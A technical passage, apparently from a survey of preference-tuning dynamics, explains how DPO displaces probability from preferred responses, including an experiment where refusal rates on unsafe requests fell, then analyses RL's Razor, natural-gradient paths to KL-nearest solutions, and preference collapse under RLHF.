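where w and l are the preferred and rejected tokens. The normalising terms cancel, and only the logits of these two tokens change. In the last row of the table, where B is preferred to D, B doubles and A falls. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting, with the model's internal representation of the prompt held fixed, the preferred token never loses probability. They conclude that squeezing does not fully explain likelihood displacement.

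However, their proof covers only single-token responses. Once two longer responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different preceding text, so the probabilities p differ and the normalising terms no longer cancel exactly. The push on the rejected response then squeezes probability at its own positions. It also affects the preferred response, because the model uses the same weights for both. The strength of this effect depends on the inner product of the hidden states, the vectors from which the model computes its logits.

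For example, suppose that after the split the preferred response has one more token and the rejected response has four. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that all five positions have the same hidden state, of length one, and the probabilities in the first row of the table. The preferred token is B and the rejected token is D each time. The total change in the logits is

(e_B − p) − 4(e_D − p) = 3p + e_B − 4e_D.

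One pair of normalising terms cancels, but three terms remain. A's logit rises by 2.1 and B's by only 1.6, so A's probability rises to 0.84 and B's falls from 0.20 to 0.15, even though the update directly raised B's logit. Squeezing can therefore lower the probability of a preferred response once the responses have more than one token.

### Finding the missing probability

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 examples from either Anthropic HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the recorded responses, paraphrases of them, answers to other questions and random strings of words. All of these became less likely during DPO. The log-probabilities of preferred responses fell more slowly than those of their paraphrases, while those of rejected responses fell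 faster than those of their paraphrases. This pattern would be expected if DPO's direct effects on the preferred and rejected responses carried over weakly to similar text.

To find where the probability had gone, they added up the log-probabilities of the tokens that the model ranked highest at each position in the preferred responses. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves from −130 to −90. Running SFT for longer before DPO made the probabilities of the other responses fall faster. This also fits the squeezing account, because longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected responses less likely.

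The rise shows that the distributions became much more peaked, but it doesn't identify a particular response that became more likely. Each top-ranked token is predicted from the preferred response's text up to that point, so the top-ranked tokens need not form a sentence together. Anything that sharpened the distributions would also raise the total. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this sharpening may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO runs.

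### Displacement through the hidden state

Squeezing alone cannot explain the simplest experiment by Razin and colleagues. They trained a model for one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, then with DPO on a single prompt that presented a statement and asked whether the model agreed. Each answer was one token. Both answers follow the same text, so the normalising terms cancel. The preferred answer usually started with most of the probability, yet its probability fell by at least 0.21 in every case.

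| Model | Preferred and rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, No with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, Yes with a leading space |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

The probabilities are averages over ten runs with different prompts, and show the largest fall during training. In the third row, the model made a harmless shift from one spelling of "yes" to others. The shifts towards an opposite answer occurred when the preferred and rejected answers were close in meaning.

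This happens because training also changes the hidden state. The logit of token z is the inner product W_z·h, where h is the hidden state and W_z is the token's unembedding, a vector of weights. A step that widens the gap between the preferred token w and the rejected token l moves h in the direction W_w − W_l. This changes the logit of every token z in proportion to W_z·(W_w − W_l), so a token outside the pair can gain more than the preferred one.

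This can favour the opposite answer, as in a model with a one-dimensional hidden state h. Suppose that the unembeddings of "Yes", "No" and "Never" are 2, −1 and −2, a crude scale of agreement, and that their starting probabilities are 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10 (fixed offsets in the logits can produce these). Training "No" over "Never" raises h by the difference between their unembeddings, −1 − (−2) = 1, which changes the three logits by 2, −1 and −2. The probabilities become 0.53, 0.45 and 0.02. The loss has fallen because "No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times, but "Yes" is now the most likely answer.

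Training also updates the unembeddings, which favours the preferred token, so the direction of the net effect depends on the model's geometry. Razin and colleagues derive only the instantaneous change in probability and treat each hidden state as if training could adjust it freely. Their theory therefore can't predict the outcome of a full run by itself.

For longer responses they propose a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden states over the positions of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

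CHES = H_w·H_l − H_w·H_w.

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. In the example with one preferred and four rejected positions, the score is 4 − 1 = 3, the number of normalising terms left over. The general formula for the change in log-probability multiplies each inner product of hidden states by a coefficient that depends on the token probabilities. The score sets these coefficients to one because they were mostly positive in the models and datasets examined.

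To test the score, Razin and colleagues took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the CHES ranking and trained a separate model on each. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores produced larger falls in the probability of the preferred responses, without exception, for all three models (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B). On the lowest-scoring subsets, that probability rose. Two simpler measures of similarity, the edit distance between the texts and the inner product of the last hidden states, did not predict displacement.

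The results were similar with IPO, whose finite target limits the gap between the two log-probabilities but does not stop both from falling.

For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive, so each additional token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one.

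### Falling refusal rates

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of such requests, and had each model write two responses per prompt. They used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not, and treated refusals as preferred. When both responses were refusals, or neither was, they used a reward model to choose between them. Training on these pairs with DPO made the models refuse fewer unsafe requests.

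| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to favour one refusal over another. The log-probabilities of the preferred refusals nevertheless fell, and the models began to comply with requests they had previously refused. Refusal rates also fell when training used only pairs of two refusals, or only pairs of two non-refusals.

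This is strong evidence that displacement can do harm, because the model was trained only to refuse, with no competing pressure to be helpful, but it doesn't show that harm is typical. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, where many answers are acceptable and displacement may be mostly harmless. Displacement is riskier in mathematics because few answers are correct, and several earlier studies had observed that DPO lowered scores on mathematical benchmarks.

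### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to add an SFT term, −λ log π(y_w|x), to the DPO loss. In the earlier example with three possible responses and one comparison, in which A beat B, policies that gave A a probability of 0.60, 0.30 or 0.03 all had a DPO loss of 0.29. With λ = 0.1, their losses become 0.34, 0.41 and 0.64, so the loss is now lowest for the policy most likely to produce A. Razin and colleagues show that the term always pushes the preferred response's probability up, although with a small λ this push may not outweigh the downward ones. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, adding the SFT term prevented the fall in refusals.

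The SFT term is explicit regularisation, but it pulls the policy towards the recorded responses rather than the reference model. If another model wrote those responses, the term may move the policy away from the reference model. The term can also be justified separately, as pessimism about errors in the reward. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes both an SFT term and separate weights for the preferred and rejected gradients. It describes a trade-off in which stronger corrections stabilise training but take it further from learning by comparison.

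In the refusal experiment, filtering out similar pairs raised refusal rates more than adding the SFT term did. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave comparable results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data is a major drawback, and they leave open whether filtering helps with general instruction following. Training on a separate set of human-labelled SORRY-Bench responses from a varied set of models also avoided the problem, without filtering.

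Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that DPO lowers the probability of text that is already more likely. They tested it on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 HH-RLHF examples. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the standard one. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude; after six epochs, it won 67% and 54%. The probabilities of other responses also fell more slowly. These results support the squeezing account, but they come from a single small model, and the size of the gain depends on the judge.

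The evidence for using the model's own responses is mixed. Yan and colleagues tested DPO on a small network, using four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses became more likely at first and then less likely, while the unseen ones gained probability. When the preferred and rejected responses both started at a probability of 0.12, to imitate the model's own samples, the unseen responses gained little and the best response peaked at about 0.6. The effects were milder than when either the preferred or the rejected responses started at 0.02.

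The paper's explanation for the decline is less convincing than the experiment. The decline more likely comes from weights that the prompts share, because if each prompt had its own independent logits, DPO would only ever raise the logit of the preferred response. The paper instead points to the gradient with respect to the rejected probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, while the gradient with respect to the preferred probability vanishes. But the weights change probabilities through their logarithms, and the DPO gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite.

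In the refusal experiment, each model wrote both responses in its own dataset, so the result shows that self-generated pairs do not guarantee safety. Sampling from the model makes the rejected response more likely, which weakens squeezing. But it can also make the two responses more alike, and similarity drives displacement in Razin and colleagues' theory. Their datasets stayed fixed after the initial sampling, so the result does not apply directly to training that samples new responses throughout.

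Two papers look more closely at the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", whose gradients DPO does not weaken enough. This is plausible because every pair starts with the same gradient weight, even if the reference model almost never produces the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each response against others for the same prompt. The paper derives a score for finding harmful tokens before an update, which might allow developers to filter out those tokens and keep the rest of the response.

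### Is this a conservative bias?

Measured by reverse KL, squeezing looks like a fairly small change at any one position. In the table, pushing D down gives a KL(new || old) of only 0.03. Even if training continued until A had all the probability, this divergence would reach only −log 0.70, or 0.36, although the forward KL, KL(old || new), would be infinite.

The small divergences also add up over a response. If 200 positions each reach 0.36, the total reverse KL is about 71, and the policy always writes one response that the reference model would produce with a probability of about e^(−71). The policy still ranks the reference model's top token first at every step, but its distribution over whole responses is far from the reference model's and much less diverse.

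Displacement through the hidden state can be even less conservative, because it doesn't always preserve the ranking. In the one-dimensional example, "Yes" went from the least likely answer to the most likely. On SORRY-Bench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from three quarters of the requests to a third. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis by Adam Fisch and coauthors in which DPO often produces policies that give even the preferred responses almost no probability.

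Offline DPO is therefore not conservative in general. The maximum-margin direction does not change this, because that direction concerns only the recorded pairs. The usual training measurements can also miss the problem. In the refusal experiment, the loss fell as intended, and the harm was visible only in the responses the tuned models generated.

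## On-policy training and the nearest solution

Offline preference training can move a model far from its reference. By contrast, Shenfeld and colleagues argue that when many policies solve a new task, on-policy training with policy gradients tends towards those closest in KL to the starting model, even without a KL penalty. They call this "RL's Razor" and use it to explain why reinforcement learning erases fewer earlier abilities than SFT.

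The evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), not from human preferences. A response earned a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, and the KL coefficient in the language-model runs was zero, so any closeness to the starting model was implicit. The lemma behind the claim is correct, but the theorem built on it needs conditions that ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't meet, and it implies much less when the reward is learned from preferences.

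### Why filtering gives the nearest policy

Rejection sampling draws responses from a model and keeps only the correct ones. For one prompt, let p be the model's distribution, S the set of correct responses and p(S) their total probability. The kept responses follow the distribution p(y|S) = p(y)/p(S). According to the lemma, among all distributions that always give a correct response, this one has the smallest reverse KL from p.

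The proof takes one line. Any distribution q that always gives a correct response satisfies

KL(q || p) = KL(q || p(·|S)) − log p(S),

because p(y) = p(S) p(y|S) for every correct y. The last term does not depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p(·|S).

For example, a prompt might have two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong answer, C, with starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The nearest policy with a perfect score gives A and B probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so A remains three times as likely as B. Its reverse KL from the starting policy is −log 0.4, or 0.92. A policy that always answers B also has a perfect score, but its reverse KL is 2.30.

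The term −log p(S) is the minimum reverse KL a model must move to answer a prompt correctly every time, and it can be small. A model that is correct 1% of the time can reach 100% with a reverse KL of 4.6 nats, regardless of how long its responses are.

Real runs usually stop short of a perfect score. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the KL divergence into a term for the change in success rate and two terms for changes within the correct and within the wrong answers. At a fixed success rate, the nearest policy makes the last two terms zero by keeping the probability ratios within each group unchanged. In the example, the nearest policy with 90% success gives the two correct answers probabilities of 0.675 and 0.225 and the wrong answer 0.1. The same split holds for forward and reverse KL, so they agree on the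 nearest policy at any success rate below 100%. At 100%, the forward KL is infinite for every policy because the starting model gives wrong answers some probability.

### The theorem and its conditions

Policy-gradient training resembles repeated filtering. With a reward of 1 or 0, one gradient step on the expected reward points in the same direction as one SFT step on the current model's own correct responses. Shenfeld and colleagues use this to describe training as an alternation between two projections:

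1. Find the distribution q_t that always succeeds and is nearest to the current policy π_t, by minimising KL(q || π_t). The lemma shows that filtering does this.
2. Find the policy π_{t+1} nearest to q_t among those that the model can represent, by minimising KL(q_t || π).

Their theorem states that policy gradient converges to the policy π that minimises KL(π || π₀) among all representable policies with a perfect score, where π₀ is the starting policy. The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, a binary reward, a convex family of representable policies and "suitable regularity conditions".

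Under the conditions in the appendix, the representable policies must form an exponential family, which roughly means their log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, up to normalisation. Every policy in the family must give every response some probability, and the family must contain a policy with a perfect score. Taken literally, these last two requirements conflict whenever a wrong response exists, because a policy with a perfect score gives wrong responses zero probability. Including the limits of the family resolves the conflict. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family, which may prevent exact convergence to the nearest solution.

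A more serious gap is that policy gradient does not carry out the second projection in full. It takes one small step towards q_t and then samples again from the new policy. If the model can represent any distribution, a full projection takes the example from (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) to (0.75, 0.25, 0) in a single round, and nothing changes afterwards. The appendix is meant to cover the case of small steps by allowing an error in each projection, provided that the errors have a finite sum.

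A finite sum of errors doesn't guarantee that training ends at the nearest solution, as the example with three answers shows. Suppose the first projection ends at (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) instead of (0.75, 0.25, 0), an error of 0.18, and every later projection is exact. The next policy is then (0.89, 0.11, 0), and training stays there. The errors add up to 0.18, but the endpoint isn't the nearest solution. Each projection starts from the current policy and doesn't use π₀, so later steps cannot undo an early error.

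### Plain gradient ascent on three answers

The following calculation, which is not from Shenfeld and colleagues, applies exact policy gradient with very small steps to a policy with a separate logit for each of the three answers.

Let w_A, w_B and w_C be the exponentials of the logits, W their sum and s the success rate. The probability of A is then w_A/W. In the general formula that *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives for softmax policies, the gradient for each logit is the answer's probability multiplied by its advantage. A correct answer has an advantage of 1 − s here, so the logit of A rises at the rate (1 − s)w_A/W. Therefore

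dw_A/dt = (1 − s)w_A²/W, and d(1/w_A)/dt = −(1 − s)/W.

The last expression is the same for B, so 1/w_B − 1/w_A stays constant during training. If the weights start equal to the probabilities, this difference is 1/0.1 − 1/0.3 = 6.67.

The three gradients also sum to zero, so the product of the weights stays at 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.018, which is enough to find the whole path. At 90% success, w_C must also be a ninth of w_A + w_B. Solving the three conditions gives weights of about 1.05, 0.13 and 0.13, or probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10.

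| Success rate | Nearest policy (A, B) | Plain gradient (A, B) | A-to-B ratio, plain gradient | Reverse KL, nearest | Reverse KL, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 0.300, 0.100 | 0.300, 0.100 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.675, 0.225 | 0.800, 0.100 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.743, 0.248 | 0.950, 0.040 | 24 | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| 99.9% | 0.749, 0.250 | 0.986, 0.013 | 74 | 0.91 | 1.14 |
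| Limit | 0.750, 0.250 | 1, 0 | infinite | 0.92 | 1.20 |

Training with the plain gradient ends with the model always giving whichever correct answer was most likely at the start. This happens because the gradient for each answer is scaled by that answer's probability. A and B earn the same reward, but the model initially produces A three times as often, so A's logit rises three times as fast and the gap widens.

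This result contradicts the theorem's conclusion but only partly undermines the practical claim. At 90% success, the plain gradient has moved the policy just 10% further in reverse KL than necessary. An SFT dataset containing only B would give a reverse KL of 1.80 at the same success rate. Even in the limit, always answering A is closer to the start than always answering B. The policy is therefore fairly conservative by reverse KL, although B has less than half the probability it would have under the nearest policy.

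Other analyses of RLVR reach the same conclusion. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model GRPO as competition among recurring types of solution and find that the correct type with the highest initial probability eventually takes over. A noisy checker slows this process but doesn't change which type takes over, as long as it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that every policy that gives only correct answers has the maximum expected reward of 1, however it divides probability among them. They prove that under GRPO the expected log-ratio of two correct answers grows in proportion to the difference between their probabilities. In a small simulation with three correct outputs and no KL penalty, the one that was most likely at the start ended up with nearly all the probability.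 When all outputs started equally likely, random differences in the samples determined which one came to dominate. Exact gradients would have kept that tie, so finite sampling is a separate cause of departure from the nearest solution.

### Natural gradient and mirror descent

A different update rule does reach the nearest solution. Natural policy gradient rescales the gradient so that the size of a step reflects the change in the policy's distribution rather than the change in its logits. As *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) explains, for a softmax policy this is the same as mirror ascent with a KL term. Each update maximises

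η E[r(y)] − KL(π || π_t),

where η is the step size and the expectation runs over responses from π. (For problems with several decisions in a row, the long-run value of each action replaces the reward.) This has the same form as the RLHF objective, with the current policy in place of the reference model.

The solution multiplies each probability by exp(η r(y)) and renormalises. After t steps the policy is proportional to π₀(y) exp(ηt r(y)). *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a more general formula that covers multi-step decision problems. A and B have the same reward, so every step multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio stays at 3 to 1. Training therefore passes through the nearest policy at each success rate and approaches (0.75, 0.25, 0).

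The formula also matches the optimum of KL-penalised RLHF with β = 1/(ηt), so early stopping and an explicit KL penalty select policies from the same path. In the example, natural gradient reaches 90% success when ηt is about 2.6. An unpenalised run stopped there ends at the same policy as a fully converged run with β = 0.38.

*Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) reported a related effect before the work on language models. An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, with value estimates from a second model, the critic. In the paper's algorithm, the actor adds the estimated value of each action to its logits, which is natural policy gradient in the simplest setting. The algorithm has no entropy bonus, forced exploration or other explicit regularisation, and it learns from a single continuous run through its environment.

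The actor's weights start at zero, so at first it chooses uniformly among its k actions. The nearest optimal policy to this start is the one that chooses uniformly among the best actions, which is also the optimal policy with the highest entropy. The main theorem in Hu, Ji and Telgarsky shows that, with high probability, every policy π_i along the path satisfies

KL(π_max || π_i) ≤ log k + 1/(1 − γ)²,

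where π_max is the highest-entropy optimal policy, γ is the discount applied to future rewards, and the KL is an average over the states that π_max visits. The left side would become infinite if the actor stopped using any of the best actions, so the bound rules out the collapse seen with the plain gradient.

But the bound is loose. With three actions, two of them optimal, and γ close to zero, it is about 2.1, which still allows a split of 99.6% to 0.4% between the two optimal actions. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky call their bias "weak" for this kind of reason. They prove that the path stays within a certain distance of the highest-entropy solution, but not that it ends there. The proof also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and it needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁶ samples to guarantee coming within ε of the optimal value.

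Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove the stronger result for an idealised version with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, which converges to the optimal policy nearest to the initial policy, measured by a KL divergence averaged over the states that a policy visits. They also prove that, for decision problems with many steps, the KL-penalised optima lie on the same path. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (2024) proves a similar result for another form of natural gradient, which measures distance between joint distributions of states and actions.

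These theorems support the principle behind RL's Razor, but they apply to a natural gradient method. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models with GRPO and AdamW, neither of which is a natural gradient method.

### How the model's structure changes the result

The outcome of plain gradient ascent also depends on how the model represents its choices. Suppose the model chooses between a correct and a wrong approach with one token and then, within the correct approach, chooses between wordings A and B with the next. As before, the correct approach has a 40% probability and the wordings split 3 to 1. The success rate now depends only on the first token, so the expected gradient for the second token's logits is zero. The ratio therefore stays at 3 to 1, and plain gradient ascent reaches the nearest solution.

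Language models write one token at a time, and both cases can occur within one response. Correct answers compete with each other when they diverge at the same token where wrong answers split off, while training puts no systematic pressure on later choices that don't affect correctness. Sampling noise still moves these later choices, and because all the choices share weights, an update to one can affect the others. The nearest solution is therefore a reasonable first approximation for RLVR, but its accuracy in a large model has to be measured.

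### Comparing four training objectives

A concurrent paper by Song Lai and coauthors argued that models lose less of their earlier abilities under reinforcement learning because it uses negative examples rather than because its data is on-policy. To separate the two factors, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four objectives.

| Objective | Source of responses | Negative examples |
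|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes |
| 1-0 Reinforce | Current model | No, only correct responses count |
| SFT | GPT-4o, correct responses only | No |
| SimPO | Correct responses from the SFT data, wrong ones from an external model | Yes |

1-0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. At the same accuracy on the new task, the two on-policy methods (GRPO and 1-0 Reinforce) had a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model than the two offline methods (SFT and SimPO). Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that on-policy data, not negative examples, explains the difference.

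The SimPO result is good evidence that negative examples alone do not keep a model close. The similarity between the two on-policy methods is less informative than it looks, because their expected gradients are almost the same. Subtracting the average reward from each response's reward, as GRPO does, leaves the expected gradient unchanged, a fact Shenfeld and colleagues use in their appendix. In the three-answer example, 1-0 Reinforce never applies a negative coefficient to C, but raising A and B lowers C through the softmax by the same expected amount. The comparison therefore shows that explicit negative coefficients are unnecessary on-policy, but it does not test what happens when nothing pushes wrong answers down.

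The four objectives also leave out offline training on the starting model's own responses. A developer could sample from π₀ once, discard the wrong answers and run SFT on the rest. By the lemma, the target of this training is exactly the nearest solution. In the three-answer example it would end at (0.75, 0.25, 0), while plain on-policy gradient ascent ends at (1, 0, 0). The important factor may therefore be that the responses come from the starting model or one close to it, rather than that the model keeps generating new ones. Another experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests this too, since SFT on responses from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between new accuracy and lost abilities.

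Filtering once yields few or no examples for a prompt that the starting model almost never answers correctly. On-policy training can make progress on such a prompt if training on other prompts raises the model's success rate on it. The two procedures also differ in finite runs, so the exact solution of the toy problem doesn't show which would keep a real model closer to its starting point.

Training on responses from the current model is not sufficient either. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied self-distillation, in which the model writes a response and a second copy of the model, the teacher, gets extra information such as a worked solution. Training then moves the model's prediction for each token towards the teacher's. The responses are on-policy, but the target isn't the model's own distribution reweighted by success.

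Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting target policy π has an excess reverse KL of

KL(π || π₀) − KL(π_near || π₀) = KL(π || π_near),

where π_near is the nearest policy with the same success rate. Suppose the teacher's extra information leads it to favour B, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The nearest policy with 90% success has a reverse KL of 0.55, and the teacher's preference for B adds 0.82. The identity holds for any policy with the same success rate as π_near, so it also covers the plain gradient, whose excess at that point is only 0.05. In experiments on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, self-distillation changed the model's responses more than GRPO did.

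### What changes with a learned reward

The theorem needs a binary reward because it concerns which of several equally good policies training selects. A correctness check gives every correct response a score of 1, so many responses can tie. A reward model fitted to human preferences almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score. If a single response scores highest, the only policy that maximises expected reward is the one that always gives that response. That policy is therefore the nearest optimum, however far it is from the starting policy.

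This example shows how much a small difference in score matters. Suppose a reward model scores A at 0.9, B at 1.0 and C at 0. The table tracks training with natural gradient, the method that finds the nearest solution under a correctness reward. Each row gives the training time ηt and the equivalent KL coefficient β.

| ηt | β | A, B, C with the learned reward | Reverse KL, learned reward | Reverse KL, correctness reward |
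|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.300, 0.100, 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.6 | 0.38 | 0.615, 0.266, 0.119 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.525, 0.475, below 0.001 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.020, 0.980, below 0.001 | 2.18 | 0.92 |
| Limit | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2.30 | 0.92 |

With the correctness reward, the policy stops changing once it has removed the wrong answer, but with the learned reward it then keeps shifting probability from A to B, even though their rewards differ by only 0.1 and that difference might be an error in the reward model. In the closed-form optimum, a reward gap of δ between two responses multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(δ/β). The ratio therefore stays close to its initial value while β is much larger than δ, and moves away from it as β falls or as an unpenalised run continues.

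The distance can be much greater for real text, because the reverse KL adds up over every token of the one remaining response. But a correctness reward never requires a reverse KL above −log p(S), because, by the lemma, the policy can keep every correct response.

Standard GRPO makes small reward gaps affect training sooner because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If half the responses are A, with a reward of 0.9, and half are B, with a reward of 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the advantages become −1 and +1. A group split evenly between wrong and correct answers would have the same advantages. Shenfeld and colleagues used a variant called Dr. GRPO, which omits this division.

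On-policy sampling still limits what training with a learned reward can reinforce, because the model must first produce a response. A response with probability 0.001 appears in only about 6% of groups of 64 samples, and the highest-scoring text overall may never appear. But this limits each update relative to the current policy, not the starting one. As high-scoring responses become more probable, new variants of them become likely enough to be sampled, and many small updates can take the policy far from the reference model.

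Developers can recreate the ties by converting the learned score to pass or fail, for instance by accepting every response above a threshold. The lemma then applies again, and the nearest solution keeps all accepted responses in their original proportions. If developers keep the raw score, the optimum no longer gives training a stopping point near the reference model, so how close the model stays depends on a KL penalty or on the number and size of training steps.

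## Loss of diversity in the tuned model

A tuned policy can stay close to its reference model and still give far fewer kinds of answer. Even a perfect optimiser would produce some of this narrowing, because the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective is itself narrower than the reference model. Finite sampling and the clipping used in common policy-gradient methods can narrow the policy further.

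### Preference collapse

For two responses A and B, the closed-form optimum gives

π_opt(A)/π_opt(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that people prefer A to B. With β = 1, the policy's odds are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by the human odds. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the policy matches the human odds only if the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. This holds even if the reward model is perfect.

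Suppose the reference model gives A 90% and B 10%. The table shows the probability of A after training.

| People who prefer A | A with β = 1 | A with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 79% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 50% | below 0.1% |

In the first row with β = 1, the human odds of 1.5 multiply the reference odds of 9 to give 13.5, so the policy favours A more strongly than people or the reference model do. In the third row, most people prefer B, but the policy still gives A a probability of 79%. A small β removes the reference model's influence, but it also exaggerates the reward gap, so the answer the majority prefers gets nearly all the probability.

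Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy gives the minority answer almost no probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-penalised optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce, and concludes that it cannot collapse. Both results are correct, but a positive probability can be negligible. An answer with a probability of 0.2% would be absent from about four in five batches of 100 samples.

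Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to see how lopsided real reference models are. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is a product over its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.7, 20 extra tokens make a response about 1,250 times less likely.

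That explanation also limits what we can learn about opinions from the measurement. Many different texts can express the same view, so a model might argue for A half the time even though each text arguing for A is far less likely than one short text arguing for B.

### The matching regulariser

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is a regulariser R that makes the optimal policy match the reward model's preferences, π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y))/Σ exp(r(x, y′)). For one prompt, the objective is the sum of π_i(r_i + R(π_i)) over the responses. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the derivative of each term must be the same at the optimum:

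r_i + d(πR)/dπ = constant, evaluated at π = π_i.

In the matching policy, r_i equals log π_i plus a constant. Substituting this gives d(πR)/dπ = −log π + constant, and integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add only constants to the expected objective. The remaining term is the average of −log π, which is the entropy of the policy and is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly.

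The usual KL penalty expands as −KL(π || π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(y|x)], where H is the entropy and the expectation is over π. The first term rewards entropy, and the second rewards responses that the reference model favours. The matching regulariser keeps only the entropy term, with a coefficient of exactly 1. In the first row of the table, it would give 60% and 40%. Replacing the KL with another divergence from the same family would not remove the bias, because the reference probability would still multiply the solution, as it does in the forward-KL optimum.

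Whether matching is desirable depends on the purpose. If 60% of users prefer A and each user sees one answer, always giving A satisfies 60% of them, while a 60–40 mix satisfies only 52%. Matching makes more sense when the model's answers are supposed to represent a population. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan and a meat dish. They require matching only for prompts without a single correct answer.

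The pure entropy bonus worked badly on text. It raised OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is, to 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and an entropy bonus rewards spreading probability over them. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only where the reference probability exceeds a threshold α and kept the ordinary KL term elsewhere.

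They tested this version on human preferences from HH-RLHF, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. Their main measure, the matching divergence, is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's preferences over two sampled responses. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with β = 1:

| Measure | Standard RLHF | Conditional matching, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
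| Matching divergence | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| KL from the reference model | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Average response length | 108 | 254 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |

The standard model had a small KL divergence from its reference, which preserved the existing imbalance and left its preferences far from those of its reward model. The improvement from matching is harder to interpret, because the responses more than doubled in length and the reported entropy fell, although the regulariser should raise it. The entropy values look like averages per token. If so, the total over a response still rose. The regulariser's bonus adds up over more tokens in a longer response, so some of the apparent gain in diversity may come from length.

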